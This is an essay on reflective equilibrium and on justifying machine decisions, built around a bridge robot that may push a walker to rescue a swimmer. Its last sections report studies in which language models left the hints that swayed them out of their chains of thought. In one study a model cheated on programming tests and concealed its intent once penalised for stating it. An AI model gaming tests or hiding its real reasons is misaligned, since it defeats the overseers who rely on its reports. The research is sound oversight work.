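Dworkin's judge, Sayre-McCord's theorist and the bridge robot all build a theory from judgements that somebody has already made. Their methods require different degrees of consistency, but all of them count a theory's fit with those judgements in its favour. Critics doubt that this fit supports the theory. If the robot's designers feel sure that it should wait, and then find a principle that requires it to wait, the match may show only that they kept looking until they found a principle that fitted their judgement.

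### Narrow and wide reflective equilibrium

In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), Nelson Goodman defended this kind of fit as a way to justify rules of inference. He argued that a rule is justified by agreeing with the inferences we accept, and an inference by agreeing with the rules we accept. When a rule and an inference clash, we give up whichever we are less willing to keep. Goodman admitted that this is circular but thought the circularity was harmless.

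Rawls brought the method into ethics and named its end point reflective equilibrium, the state in which neither principles nor judgements need further adjustment. He started from considered judgements, the ones people make when they are calm and informed and have nothing to gain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, people have considered judgements at every level of generality, not only about particular cases. A judgement expresses what a person thinks, while a principle is a candidate for representing that thinking and must cover more than one case.

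The equilibrium is narrow if only principles and judgements have to fit each other. Norman Daniels argued in 1979 for a wide equilibrium, which also includes background theories, such as accounts of what a person is or what morality does for a society. He required these theories to have some support besides the judgements the principles are meant to fit. Otherwise the theories would add nothing to the support those judgements already give the principles.

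In the bridge case, a narrow equilibrium might consist of the designers' verdicts and a rule that yields them. To reach a wide one, they would also have to reconcile the rule with, for example, a theory of why pushing someone is worse than failing to save them.

### A formula for equilibrium

*Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun, 2021) turns the method into a procedure a computer can run. It starts with a fixed pool of N sentences and their negations, and the arguments that connect them. An agent has a set of commitments C, the sentences it accepts, and a theory T, a consistent set of sentences that serve as principles. The commitments may contain a hidden contradiction, but never both a sentence and its negation.

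Three measures, each at most 1, determine how good a pairing of commitments and theory is:

- Account: A = 1 − (D/N)². D increases by 1 for each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and by 0.3 for each implication of the theory that the agent does not accept.
- Systematicity: S = 1 − ((p − 1)/c)², where p is the number of principles and c is the number of sentences that follow from them, including the principles themselves.
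- Faithfulness: F = 1 − (L/N)², where L is the number of initial commitments that the agent has dropped or now denies.

The overall score is a weighted sum:

Z = αA·A + αS·S + αF·F

The weights add up to 1. In their main examples, Beisbart and colleagues use αA = 0.35, αS = 0.55 and αF = 0.10.

The agent first picks the theory that scores best with its current commitments, then picks the commitments that score best with that theory, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. The process always ends because the score never falls and the number of possible states is finite.

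In one example with seven sentences, s₁ implies s₃, s₄, s₅ and the negation of s₆, while s₂ implies s₅, s₆, s₇ and the negation of s₄. An agent that starts by accepting s₂, s₃, s₄ and s₅ has contradictory commitments, because s₂ rules out s₄. It gives up s₂ and ends with s₁ as its only principle, because s₁ implies its other three commitments. If the agent starts with s₃ to s₇ instead, two end states score equally well, one built on s₁ and one on s₂, and it reaches one of them at random.

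Beisbart and colleagues also ran the process from 500 random starting points, and 95 per cent of the runs reached a state with the highest possible score. In 75 per cent of those runs, the theory implied all of the agent's commitments and nothing else, which they call a full equilibrium.

### How the weights choose the theory

The effect of the weights is easy to see in a small case. Suppose the robot's designers start with five commitments:

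1. The robot should minimise the expected number of deaths.
2. If someone is drowning and the bridge is clear, it should rescue them.
3. If someone is on the bridge and nobody is drowning, it should wait.
4. If the swimmer is in much more danger than the person on the bridge, it should cross.
5. Anyone the robot pushes deserves compensation, even if pushing was right.

The first commitment implies the next three but has no bearing on the fifth. The designers can accept this gap, add the fifth commitment as a second principle, or give it up. Each option carries a penalty of (1/5)² = 0.04 on exactly one measure.

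| Option | Falls to 0.96 | Z with weights 0.35, 0.55, 0.10 | Z with weights 0.35, 0.10, 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One principle, keep the fifth commitment | Account | 0.986 | 0.986 |
| Two principles, keep the fifth commitment | Systematicity | 0.978 | 0.996 |
| One principle, drop the fifth commitment | Faithfulness | 0.996 | 0.978 |

With the published weights, the designers should stop believing in compensation. If the weights on systematicity and faithfulness are swapped, they should instead make compensation a principle, even though nobody has learned anything new about it. Beisbart and colleagues discuss whether the method, the topic or the agent should fix the weights, and leave the question open. They concede that if agents may set their own weights, the method could seem quite arbitrary.

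The order of the steps can also matter. With weights of 0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness, dropping the fifth commitment still scores highest, at 0.996. But designers who follow the procedure begin by choosing a theory for all five commitments, and at that step two principles score higher (0.986) than one (0.978). The two-principle theory matches the commitments perfectly, so the process ends before reaching the highest-scoring state.

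### Do different starting points lead to the same theory?

Later simulations with the same model and those last weights paired random starting points that shared the same pool of sentences and arguments, to measure how often agents end up in agreement. In 2,444 pairs, each starting point led to exactly one full equilibrium, and in 648 of these pairs, about 27 per cent, the two agents reached the same one. Among all pairs of full equilibria, 31 per cent agreed in the weaker sense that they could be combined without contradiction, compared with 7 per cent of the pairs of starting points that led to them.

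The simulations also covered every possible starting point in 30 small structures. In a typical structure, about 870 starting points led to a full equilibrium, but they reached only 22 different equilibria. The method therefore discards most combinations of views. Yet in all 30 structures, every sentence and its negation each appeared in some equilibrium, so an agent could have reached either one from suitable starting commitments.

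In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) built a different model, in which agents consider cases one at a time. Each case is a string of answers to yes-or-no questions, such as whether someone is drowning, whether someone is in the way, and whether a lifeguard is coming. A principle consists of a central case and a tolerance, which fixes how far another case may differ from the central one and still fall under the principle. Some cases come with an intuition, and if it conflicts with the principle, the agent can suppress the intuition, change the central case or the tolerance, or return to the case later.

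The model guarantees that each agent reaches an equilibrium of its own. Ten agents that started with different principles ended, on average, with close to ten different equilibria. They agreed more when they all started with the same principle, but the more intuitions they had, the more they diverged, because each conflict was another chance to respond differently. They came close to full agreement only when they also shared their habits for handling conflicts, their ranking of the features, the number of their intuitions and the order of the cases.

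This model probably exaggerates the divergence. Its agents never reopen a case after classifying it, so an early choice restricts all the later ones. Goodman and Rawls, by contrast, let people take back any judgement. The agents also never communicate. Baumgaertner and Lassiter expect communication to help, and mention legal precedent as one way for a group to coordinate. But precedent can produce agreement by making later judges follow earlier ones, and such agreement is no evidence that the earlier judges were right.

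How much divergence matters depends on what a moral theory is supposed to do. If there is one correct theory, at most one of two conflicting equilibria can be wholly right, and an agent can't tell just from reaching equilibrium whether its own is the right one. A constructivist can allow that different people have different justified theories. That is harder to accept on the bridge, where two companies with incompatible theories could each claim that its robot was justified.

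### Coherent prejudice

Richard Brandt argued that making our moral beliefs more coherent only rearranges our prejudices, and gives us no reason to trust them, unless some of the beliefs were already credible for a reason other than their coherence. R. M. Hare complained that Rawls tested his theory against opinions he expected his readers to share. Peter Singer suspected that many of those opinions come from abandoned religious doctrines and from customs that suited societies that no longer exist.

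Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath illustrated the objection in 2010 with an imagined person whose considered judgements include a requirement to kill people at random now and then. He could follow the method correctly, reach equilibrium and still accept the requirement. It is very hard to believe that he would be justified in accepting it.

Suppose the designers start with the principle that a resident's life always comes before a visitor's, and with every verdict on the bridge that follows from it. Their single principle accounts for all their commitments, and they have abandoned none of them. Account, systematicity and faithfulness therefore all equal 1, so the formula gives a score of 1 whatever the weights are, and the method gives the designers no reason to change anything.

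Beisbart and colleagues reply that whether the charge of conservatism holds depends on the weights, since a low weight for faithfulness makes starting commitments easier to give up. Freivogel, in *Is Reflective Equilibrium too Conservative?*, tested this with 11,250 simulated set-ups. He compared the model with two lazy procedures. One finds the fewest principles that yield the initial commitments and accepts whatever follows from them. The other keeps the commitments if they are consistent and otherwise drops one at random. The model did better than both at moving away from its starting point and removing inconsistencies, but only under one of the two weightings he reported. The weightings that did well generally gave a lot of weight to account and systematicity.

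This answers the complaint that the method hardly changes anything, but not the complaint about prejudice, because an agent can move a long way from its starting point and be no nearer the truth. Setting the weight on faithfulness to zero would not help the designers, because every theory with one principle would then score 1 once they had trimmed their commitments to match it. "Residents first" would tie with "everyone counts equally" and with "visitors first". The method needs the starting commitments to choose between theories, so if those commitments all agree, it can be no better than they are.

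Real prejudices seldom fit so neatly with everything else a person believes. The designers who favour residents probably also believe that a visitor fears drowning as much as a resident does, and that where someone lives makes no difference to how bad it is to die. These beliefs count against the prejudice once the designers have to reconcile them with it. This is a good argument for Daniels's wide equilibrium, but it doesn't guarantee that the prejudice will be given up. People attached enough to a prejudice can change the background theory instead, as defenders of slavery did when they produced theories about the people they enslaved.

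Kelly and McGrath suggest starting only from judgements that a person is already justified in holding. That would exclude the random killer's requirement, but it concedes most of Brandt's point, because fit would then pass justification from some beliefs to others and something else would have to supply it initially. Defenders of the method can answer that critics have nothing better to offer. Anyone who condemns the designers' prejudice also relies on a moral judgement, and would probably defend that judgement partly by how well it fits with others. T. M. Scanlon has argued that reflective equilibrium is the only defensible method in moral matters. Even if he is right, the method could still leave some people with moral beliefs that fit together but are mistaken.

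### Philosophers and the order of cases

Whether considered judgements deserve any initial trust is partly an empirical question. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave professional philosophers, other academics and non-academics moral scenarios in varying orders. Two were versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. In Switch, someone can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In Push, someone can stop it only by pushing a person into its path.

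The doctrine of double effect, which holds that it can be permissible to cause a harm as a side effect that it would be wrong to cause as a means, is the usual ground for treating the two cases differently. The death in Switch is a side effect, while in Push the victim's body is what stops the boxcar. (On the bridge, the push would be a side effect, since the robot would reach the swimmer just as well if nobody were in its way.)

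Order affected the verdicts of all three groups to a similar degree. People are less inclined to accept Switch when they have just judged Push. A smaller share of philosophers rated the two cases as equivalent when they saw Switch first (54 per cent) than when they saw Push first. Philosophers' endorsement of the doctrine of double effect later in the questionnaire also varied with the order, and 62 per cent of those who saw Switch first endorsed it. The effects were no smaller among philosophers with a doctorate and a specialism in ethics than among the others.

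This looks like a small, natural instance of fitting principles to judgements. The order of two questions influenced the philosophers' verdicts, and they then tended to accept a principle that agreed with those verdicts. Such agreement does not support the principle, because the arbitrary order of the questions helped to produce both the verdicts and the acceptance of the principle.

The effect on principles is less certain than the effect on verdicts, and Schwitzgebel and Cushman called the evidence for it tentative. In a later review of their results, they reported that philosophers' principles had shifted as predicted for double effect and for moral luck (whether the outcome of an act affects how wrong it was), but not for the distinction between acts and omissions. Among non-philosophers the pattern was reversed. Some effects made little sense as attempts to match principles to cases.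 For example, the order of the moral luck scenarios influenced philosophers' views on double effect. The fit between principles and verdicts was also loose. Since 54 per cent of the Switch-first group treated the cases as equivalent and 62 per cent endorsed the doctrine, at least 16 per cent did both.

A defender of reflective equilibrium can object that filling in a questionnaire is not reflecting. Schwitzgebel and Cushman addressed part of this objection in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection* (2015). According to *Professional Philosophers' Susceptibility to Order Effects and Framing Effects* (2014), a blog post about the draft, they recruited hundreds of academics with graduate degrees in philosophy and a comparison group with graduate degrees in other fields. Participants judged trolley cases in different orders and chose between responses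 to a deadly disease, with the same outcomes described as either lives saved or lives lost.

The order and wording of the cases swayed the philosophers at least as much as they did the comparison group. Making participants wait and encouraging them to consider other versions of the case, or other ways of describing it, did not reduce the effects. The effects were also no smaller among people who knew the trolley problem, claimed expertise on the issues being tested, or said they had held a stable opinion beforehand. These results count against the hope that Rawls's conditions of calm and care will filter out such influences. However, the participants paused only briefly, whereas reaching a wide equilibrium might take months of revision.

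The 2015 study supports the earlier finding about verdicts, though the same two researchers ran both studies. Other researchers have found related biases. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich reported in 2013 that philosophers' moral judgements depended on whether they imagined themselves as the agent or an observer, about as much as other people's did. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, treats such results as a challenge to the "expertise defence", the claim that findings about untrained people do not carry over to philosophers. These results concern verdicts about cases, so they give less support to the claim that the order of cases also changes people's principles.

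### Testing the method for correction

A method that justifies beliefs should at least tend to correct mistakes. The example with seven sentences shows that fitting principles to judgements can correct one kind of mistake and add to another. The agent began by accepting s₂, s₃, s₄ and s₅, and ended by accepting s₁, s₃, s₄ and s₅ and denying s₂ and s₆. If s₁ is true, the agent started with one mistake, s₂, and finished with none. If s₂ is true instead, the agent's only certain mistake at the start was s₄, but by the end it was also wrong about s₁, s₂ and s₆. In both cases the agent kept the judgements that fitted together and rejected s₂ because it didn't fit, even though s₂ was true in the second case.

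A principle's fit with our judgements is better evidence for it when mistakes in those judgements are independent. Suppose three judgements support a principle, and each has a 0.2 chance of being wrong. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.2³ = 0.008. If one upbringing produced all three, so that they are either all right or all wrong, the chance is 0.2. Prejudices are dangerous because a single source produces many judgements that support one another.

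The same reasoning applies to convergence. If people with very different upbringings and interests reached the same principles, a shared prejudice would be hard to accept as the explanation, although a bias that all humans have might still explain it. Agreement among designers who trained at the same company would count for much less. The simulations don't show whether real people would converge, because the simulated agents begin with random sentences and cannot argue with one another.

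Whether the method corrects mistakes is harder to test in ethics than in inference, Goodman's own subject, because people disagree about what the moral mistakes are. Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett argued in 1980 that the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of losses makes a win more likely, may fit both the inferences many people make and the rules they would accept on reflection. If so, those people can be in at least a narrow equilibrium and still reason badly. A theory of probability would correct them only if they gave it more weight than their habits.

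Nearly everyone would recognise an order effect in ethics as a mistake, since hardly anyone thinks that the order of two questions affects whether pushing someone is wrong. Researchers could give Switch first to one group and Push first to another, and then have both groups spend several weeks adjusting their principles, verdicts and background theories. If the groups' views on double effect drew closer together, the method would have removed an irrelevant influence. If the gap did not narrow, the participants would only have found better arguments for what the questionnaire had led them to say. The robot's designers could run the same test by giving two teams the same bridge cases in different orders before either team writes down a rule.

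## Who is owed the justification, and whether it must give the real reason

Even if both teams of designers arrived at the same rule, the people on the bridge and in the water would have had no say in it. On one view this doesn't matter, because a choice is justified if it follows from the agent's own well-considered theory. This is how a conscientious objector can be justified when nobody around him agrees. On a rival view, an agent has to be able to justify its choice to the people it affects. That does not give every stubborn person a veto, so defenders of this view have to say whose disagreement counts.

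### Principles nobody could reasonably reject

T. M. Scanlon gave the best-known answer in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). He argued that an act is wrong if it breaks any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject as a basis for informed and unforced agreement. Someone can reasonably reject a principle that permits pushing, for example, if her objection to it is stronger than any objection others have to at least one alternative.

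Scanlon compares individuals' objections one by one and does not add them up. In his example, a technician called Jones is trapped under equipment at a television station and is receiving painful shocks. Rescuing him would interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. However many people are watching, no single viewer's objection to the interruption is as strong as Jones's objection to being left there.

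A consistent theory can easily fail this test. The principle that a resident's life always comes before a visitor's is clear and fits all the convictions of the designers who hold it. But a drowning visitor has as much to lose as a resident, and the visitor's objection to this principle is stronger than any resident's objection to one that treats residents and visitors alike.

The test is harder to apply to the bridge. Suppose again that the person pushed would die with probability 0.3 and that the swimmer will certainly die if the robot waits. If everyone in town walks and swims equally often, a rule of crossing makes each of them safer, so nobody has much reason to reject it in advance. But if the robot pushes someone and she dies, her objection seems as strong as a drowned swimmer's would have been. Philosophers who accept Scanlon's approach disagree about whether to compare objections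 before or after the outcome is known. If the walkers are commuters and the swimmers are tourists, even comparing objections beforehand is difficult, because the commuters bear a risk for the sake of the tourists.

Critics such as Judith Jarvis Thomson have objected that the test reverses the order of explanation. They argue that pushing people in for fun is wrong because of what it does to them, which is also why they could reject a principle allowing it. Scanlon can agree that the harm is the reason for rejection. He adds that it bears on what others may do because we have reason to live with people on terms they could accept. But his test still requires judgements about which objections are strong, and Thomas Nagel has suggested that in some conflicts every principle may be open to reasonable rejection.

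### A theory that works only in secret

John Rawls added a different requirement, the publicity condition, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). The parties in his original position choose principles on the understanding that everyone will know them and know that others accept them.

Utilitarianism can fail the demand for a public justification. Henry Sidgwick accepted that, on utilitarian principles, it may be right to do in secret what it would be wrong to recommend openly. Suppose a robot's rule for bridge crossings saves two lives a year as long as nobody knows about it. If people find out, some avoid the bridge and swim instead, and three more drown. A utilitarian owner should then keep the rule and hide it. His theory is consistent, since it gives the robot one order in each situation, but he can't explain that order to the public without defeating its purpose.

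In this example, two more people die each year if the rule is public. Defenders of publicity can reply that people who don't know the rule cannot avoid the risk, or contest the owner's claim that the rule saves lives. Secrecy would also remove the protection against abuse of power that Dworkin wanted from a public theory.

Publishing a rule is not enough to justify it. A town could post "residents first" on a sign without giving visitors any reason to accept the rule. Rawls later asked that the full justification of public principles also be open to everyone, which rules out a list of verdicts without reasons.

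### Choosing a theory in a dialogue

Scanlon and Rawls both imagine an agreement. Governatori and colleagues turn this idea into a dialogue procedure. The agents start with a theory and propose alternatives in each round. A choice function selects one, which becomes the current theory, and the dialogue ends when nobody proposes another. Each theory has a utility for each agent. Governatori and colleagues sketch two ways to calculate it, from the value of complying with the rules or from the value of the conclusions the theory supports.

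Suppose one agent walks over the bridge every day and another swims below it. Here are three theories for the robot, with invented utilities.

| Theory | Walker | Swimmer | Total | Worst off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: never push | 6 | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| B: cross whenever the swimmer is in greater danger | 2 | 9 | 11 | 2 |
| C: sound a horn, wait, then cross if the swimmer is in much greater danger | 4 | 5 | 9 | 4 |

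A choice function that maximises total welfare selects B. One that maximises the utility of whoever is worst off, known as maximin, selects C.

Both results depend on measuring the two people's utilities on a common scale. If we multiply the walker's figures by three, the totals become 19, 15 and 17, and the lowest figures become 1, 6 and 5. A then ranks first by total welfare and B ranks first by maximin, although neither person's preferences have changed.

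Pareto efficiency needs no common scale. A theory is Pareto optimal if no alternative would make someone better off without making anyone worse off. All three theories are optimal, so the criterion cannot be used to choose between them. The three tax proposals in the example by Governatori and colleagues are also all optimal. They nevertheless use the criterion to select the amnesty, because it is the only improvement on the existing rules that leaves nobody worse off. If the walker and the swimmer also required such an improvement, they would have to keep whichever of the three theories the robot already followed, since any change would hurt one of them.

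Requiring only Pareto optimality can produce a worse result. Governatori and colleagues state that a dialogue with this choice function ends in a theory that is optimal among all those proposed, provided that the current theory always remains an option, but this does not hold in general. Suppose two agents begin with utilities of 3 and 3, and somebody proposes a theory that would give them 4 and 1. Neither theory is better for both, so the choice function may select the new one. For the same reason, it may then replace that theory with one that would give them 2 and 2. If the dialogue stops there, both agents are worse off than when they started. Requiring every step to be a Pareto improvement prevents this, but it also lets anyone who benefits from the current rules block a change.

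Governatori and colleagues also define an "impartial" choice as one made by drawing a proposal at random. They connect it with Rawls, though they don't claim to reproduce his argument. In Rawls's original position, impartiality comes from ignorance. The walker and the swimmer would have to choose without knowing which of them they would turn out to be. Someone who gave each position an equal chance and maximised expected utility would choose B, and someone who feared the worse position would choose C, but neither would draw lots among all three. A lottery is also easy to manipulate. If the walker proposed nine slightly different versions of A, one of them would win with probability 9/11.

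A dialogue that uses maximin comes closest to Scanlon's test, because it gives most weight to the person with the lowest utility. But maximin does not account for how people came to be badly off. In the tax example, the proposal with harsh punishment leaves the evader with a utility of 0, so it fails under maximin. On Scanlon's approach, the evader's objection is much weaker, because he could have avoided the punishment by paying his taxes. The walker may also have an objection to being pushed that her utility does not reflect.

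### Merging the norms of several parties

A dialogue ends with one theory for everyone. In a design called the Jiminy advisor, the parties keep their own norms, and the machine combines them when it has to decide. Liao, Pardo and colleagues (2023), in *The Jiminy Advisor*, name it after the cricket who acts as Pinocchio's conscience. Their example is a smart speaker whose data point to a danger to many lives. Three stakeholders have supplied norms:

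- The law requires the device to comply with the law, and requires companies doing business in Norway to comply with the GDPR, the European data protection regulation.
- The user wants devices that collect data to protect privacy, and devices that learn of a grave danger to report it.
- The manufacturer wants a device that detects such a danger to collect data without permission. It also states that being registered in Norway, as it is, counts as doing business there.

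Some of these demands clash. In the example, protecting privacy is incompatible with reporting the danger, with collecting data without permission and with complying with the law. The advisor has four ways to look for a recommendation without a clash:

1. It considers each stakeholder separately. The law's norms yield "comply with the law", the user's yield "protect privacy" and the manufacturer's yield "collect data". Each of these conflicts with the other two.
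2. It puts everyone's arguments together and works out which of them can stand up to attack. Two sets of demands survive. One says to protect privacy, and the other says to collect data and report the danger.
3. It puts the norms themselves together, so that an argument can use norms from several stakeholders. The manufacturer's statement about Norway now triggers the law's norm about the GDPR. This adds a demand, and three sets survive instead of two.
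4. It ranks the stakeholders for the situation. The law comes before the manufacturer when a device collects data, and before the user when there is a grave danger. Only one set survives, which says to comply with the law and the GDPR and to report the danger.

Combining norms does not always make the conflict worse. In a variation where the law permits the company not to protect privacy, instead of requiring it to comply with the GDPR, the third step resolves the whole conflict and the advisor doesn't have to rank anyone.

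The advisor can also explain that it recommends reporting because the argument for complying with the law defeated the argument for privacy, which was the only argument against reporting. The user may notice that her own norm about reporting has prevailed over her own norm about privacy. But if she asks why the law ranks above her when there is a danger, the advisor can cite only the ranking. Liao and colleagues take the ranking as given, though they prevent a stakeholder from using its own disputed description of the facts to trigger a ranking in its favour.

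Liao and colleagues leave the conflicts to the advisor, although designers could settle them before they sell the device. In a short summary of the work, they explain that stakeholders may change during the device's lifetime, and that leaving the conflicts to the advisor lets people trace which stakeholder supported which decision.

An earlier design shows how much can depend on a technical choice. Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre (2019), in *Building Jiminy Cricket*, imagine a house that detects a teenager smoking marijuana where this is illegal. The parents' norms favour telling them but not the police, while the law's norms favour calling the police. Each side's arguments serve certain values, with legality ranked highest and health lowest. One way to compare the two sets of values is to check whether each value on one side has a match at least as important on the other, and with this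 method the house calls the police. Another method in effect compares only the least important value on each side, which is health for both, so the result is a tie. The family would have trouble accepting a police visit that depended on which method an engineer preferred.

Liao and colleagues expect certifying authorities to supply the order of values, and they leave open how to treat all stakeholders fairly. For instance, a user who adds her norms after seeing everybody else's might have an unfair advantage. Scanlon's test would also cover people whom the example leaves out, such as a guest whose conversation the speaker records. She has no norms in the system, although her privacy is at stake too.

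### Responding to the right features

A justification may have to give the reason that moved the agent, not just a reason that others could accept. A reason that did not move the agent is a rationalisation, even if it is a good one.

Knoks and Slavkovik use the idea of a fitting response, one that "gets things right". A donor to Doctors Without Borders responds fittingly if she gives because people are dying, but not if she gives the same amount because most doctors have brown eyes or because it makes her look good. Knoks and Slavkovik connect justification with fittingness, so on this view justification concerns what an agent responds to as well as what it does.

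This helps to explain why "it maximised the reward" is such a poor justification. One of their examples is a deliberately odd problem called Cake or Death, which comes from work by David Abel and colleagues. A machine does not know whether it is ethical to bake people a cake or to kill them. Baking earns a reward of 1 in the state where baking is ethical, and killing three people earns 3 in the state where killing is. The machine can also ask a companion which state it is in. If the two states are equally likely, asking is free and a wrong act earns nothing, then:

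- baking at once has an expected reward of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5;
- killing at once has an expected reward of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5;
- asking first has an expected reward of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.

A reward-maximising machine does whatever earns the reward. If it bakes a cake, it does so because that maximises the reward, and if killing three people maximised the reward, it would have the same reason to kill them. Knoks and Slavkovik conclude that any moral behaviour by such a machine is incidental. If the reward tracks something that matters, such as people's lives, then the fact about their lives justifies the act, rather than the reward.

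Knoks and Slavkovik are more favourable to systems with a separate reward for each value, because several rewards can represent different kinds of reasons. One such system, by Manel Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, ranks its values in a fixed order. Knoks and Slavkovik object that the relative importance of two moral factors can change with the situation. Saving a drowning child matters more than keeping a promise to meet a friend, but a promise may sometimes matter more than a small benefit to a child.

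A swimmer whom the robot rescues might not care why it acted, and whether the act was right seems to depend mostly on the danger to her and to others. The real reason matters more for predicting what the robot will do next. Suppose the robot crosses because the swimmer is wearing a red cap, and its owner says that it crossed because she was drowning. She was, and that does support the act. But people who hear this explanation will expect the robot to rescue the next swimmer too, and if his cap is blue, he will drown. Inspectors can test for this in simulation by changing the cap and then the danger, and seeing which change affects what the robot does.

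An argument-based system such as the Jiminy advisor is better placed to give its real reasons, because its explanation comes from the same arguments that produced its recommendation. This does little to ensure that the people who set it up give theirs. A manufacturer might rank the law above the user to limit its own liability, but tell customers that it did so to protect the public. The system's explanation of its decision would still be accurate, even though the manufacturer's explanation of the ranking was a rationalisation.

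### What people accept from a machine

*The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement* reports three experiments, with 3,596 participants in total, about robots that violate one norm to uphold another. Justifications that named the norms and values the act upheld did more than mere explanations to reduce moral disapproval and restore the robot's perceived trustworthiness, even among people who disagreed with what the robot had done. The researchers suggest that people blame the robot for the particular violation but also credit it with a general ability to make trustworthy decisions.

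This supports the hope that people can accept a justification without accepting the verdict. The family of someone the robot pushed might think it should have waited, but still trust it more if it said whose life it was trying to save. But a robot could win that trust without deserving it. A robot that crossed because of the red cap could give the same explanation, and people who could not see inside it would have no reason to respond differently.

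Listeners notice when a reason doesn't suit the speaker. Earlier studies had found that when a person or a robot makes an overly generous offer without enough explanation, people imagine hidden risks or bad intentions, called phantom costs. In those studies, an agent offered people a cookie and two dollars, and explained that it had eaten cookies with friends. A replication involving Vonasch also measured how plausible this explanation sounded. People found it implausible from a robot, but not from a human. The implausibility increased the phantom costs, reduced trust in the robot and made people less likely to accept the offer.

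People can therefore notice when a reason could not be true of a robot, but they are much less likely to notice a false reason that could be true of one. A company that wants people to trust its robot has an incentive to find false reasons that could be true.

### What language models leave out

Language models make it possible to test stated reasons on a large scale, because many of them write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When a model changed its answer to match the hint, the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 per cent of these cases on average, and DeepSeek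 R1 in 39 per cent.

Iván Arcuschin and colleagues found something similar without planting hints, in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025). They asked models pairs of questions of the form "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", in separate conversations. Some models gave the same answer to both, with a plausible argument each time. The rate was 13 per cent for GPT-4o mini and 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length first. A reader who saw only one of the arguments might be satisfied, since noticing the contradiction requires comparing the two.

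Despite these results, a chain of thought can still show what influenced a model. In 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, repeated the hint experiments with hints that a model could use only by working through several steps. The models' written reasoning nearly always revealed that they were using the hint. A model may be able to act on a professor's remark without mentioning it, but it apparently has to write out a long calculation to do it. A moral choice could resemble either case. If a model favours one side because of a user's tone, that influence may be as easy to leave out of the written reasoning as the professor's remark.

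The companies have since replaced the models in these studies, so the percentages may no longer hold. The studies also dealt mostly with factual questions, so they are only indirect evidence about moral ones.

### When acceptable reasons hide the real ones

An agent whose stated reason is unacceptable can change its choice, or keep the choice and state a different reason. If others check only the statement, changing the reason is usually easier. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI report an example from training in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). A model had learned to cheat on programming tasks, for example by making tests pass without solving the problem, and it often wrote in its chain of thought that it meant to do so. When the researchers penalised it for such thoughts, it cheated a little less at first, but with enough training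 it went on cheating and stopped writing about it.

Demanding uniform reasons can have the same effect. Suppose the robot's owner must give a reason for every crossing, and the only reason the town accepts is that the swimmer was in greater danger than the person on the bridge. The robot in fact crosses whenever its package is late. Of 100 conflicts, the swimmer is in greater danger in 80, and the package is late in 50. If lateness is unrelated to danger, the conflicts divide as follows.

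| | Swimmer in greater danger | Swimmer not in greater danger |
|---|---|---|
| Robot crosses (package late) | 40 | 10 |
| Robot waits (package on time) | 40 | 10 |

An inspector who reviews only the crossings will find that the official reason fits 40 of the 50, and may treat the other ten as mistakes. If she also reviews the times the robot waited, she will find 40 swimmers in greater danger whom it left in the water. The robot was just as likely to cross when the swimmer was in less danger, so the official reason cannot be why it crossed.

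This inspection works because the town recognises a single reason for crossing and expects the robot to act on it every time. If r₁ and r₂ were unranked, the owner could defend either act with a real and acceptable reason, and nobody could use a record of the robot's choices to refute him. A ranking makes this rationalisation harder, as long as people compare it with what the robot does and not only what its owner says. Principles that designers fitted to their earlier verdicts need the same check on new cases.

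The town could also stop penalising candour. Baker and colleagues recommend against putting strong pressure on a model's chain of thought, so that people can keep learning from it. Similarly, inspectors could judge the owner's account for accuracy, and judge separately whether the reasons support the crossing. An owner who admitted that the robot had crossed because of a late package would have to repair the robot and answer for the push, but would face no extra penalty for telling the truth.

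Even so, the family of the person the robot pushed may find his explanation hard to hear. Suppose the swimmer really was in much greater danger. He can truthfully tell them that there was a good reason to cross, but that it was not the robot's reason. The good reason bears on whether the robot should have crossed. The family still has a complaint against him that the swimmer's rescue does not answer, because he put a machine on the bridge that would have pushed their relative for the sake of a package.
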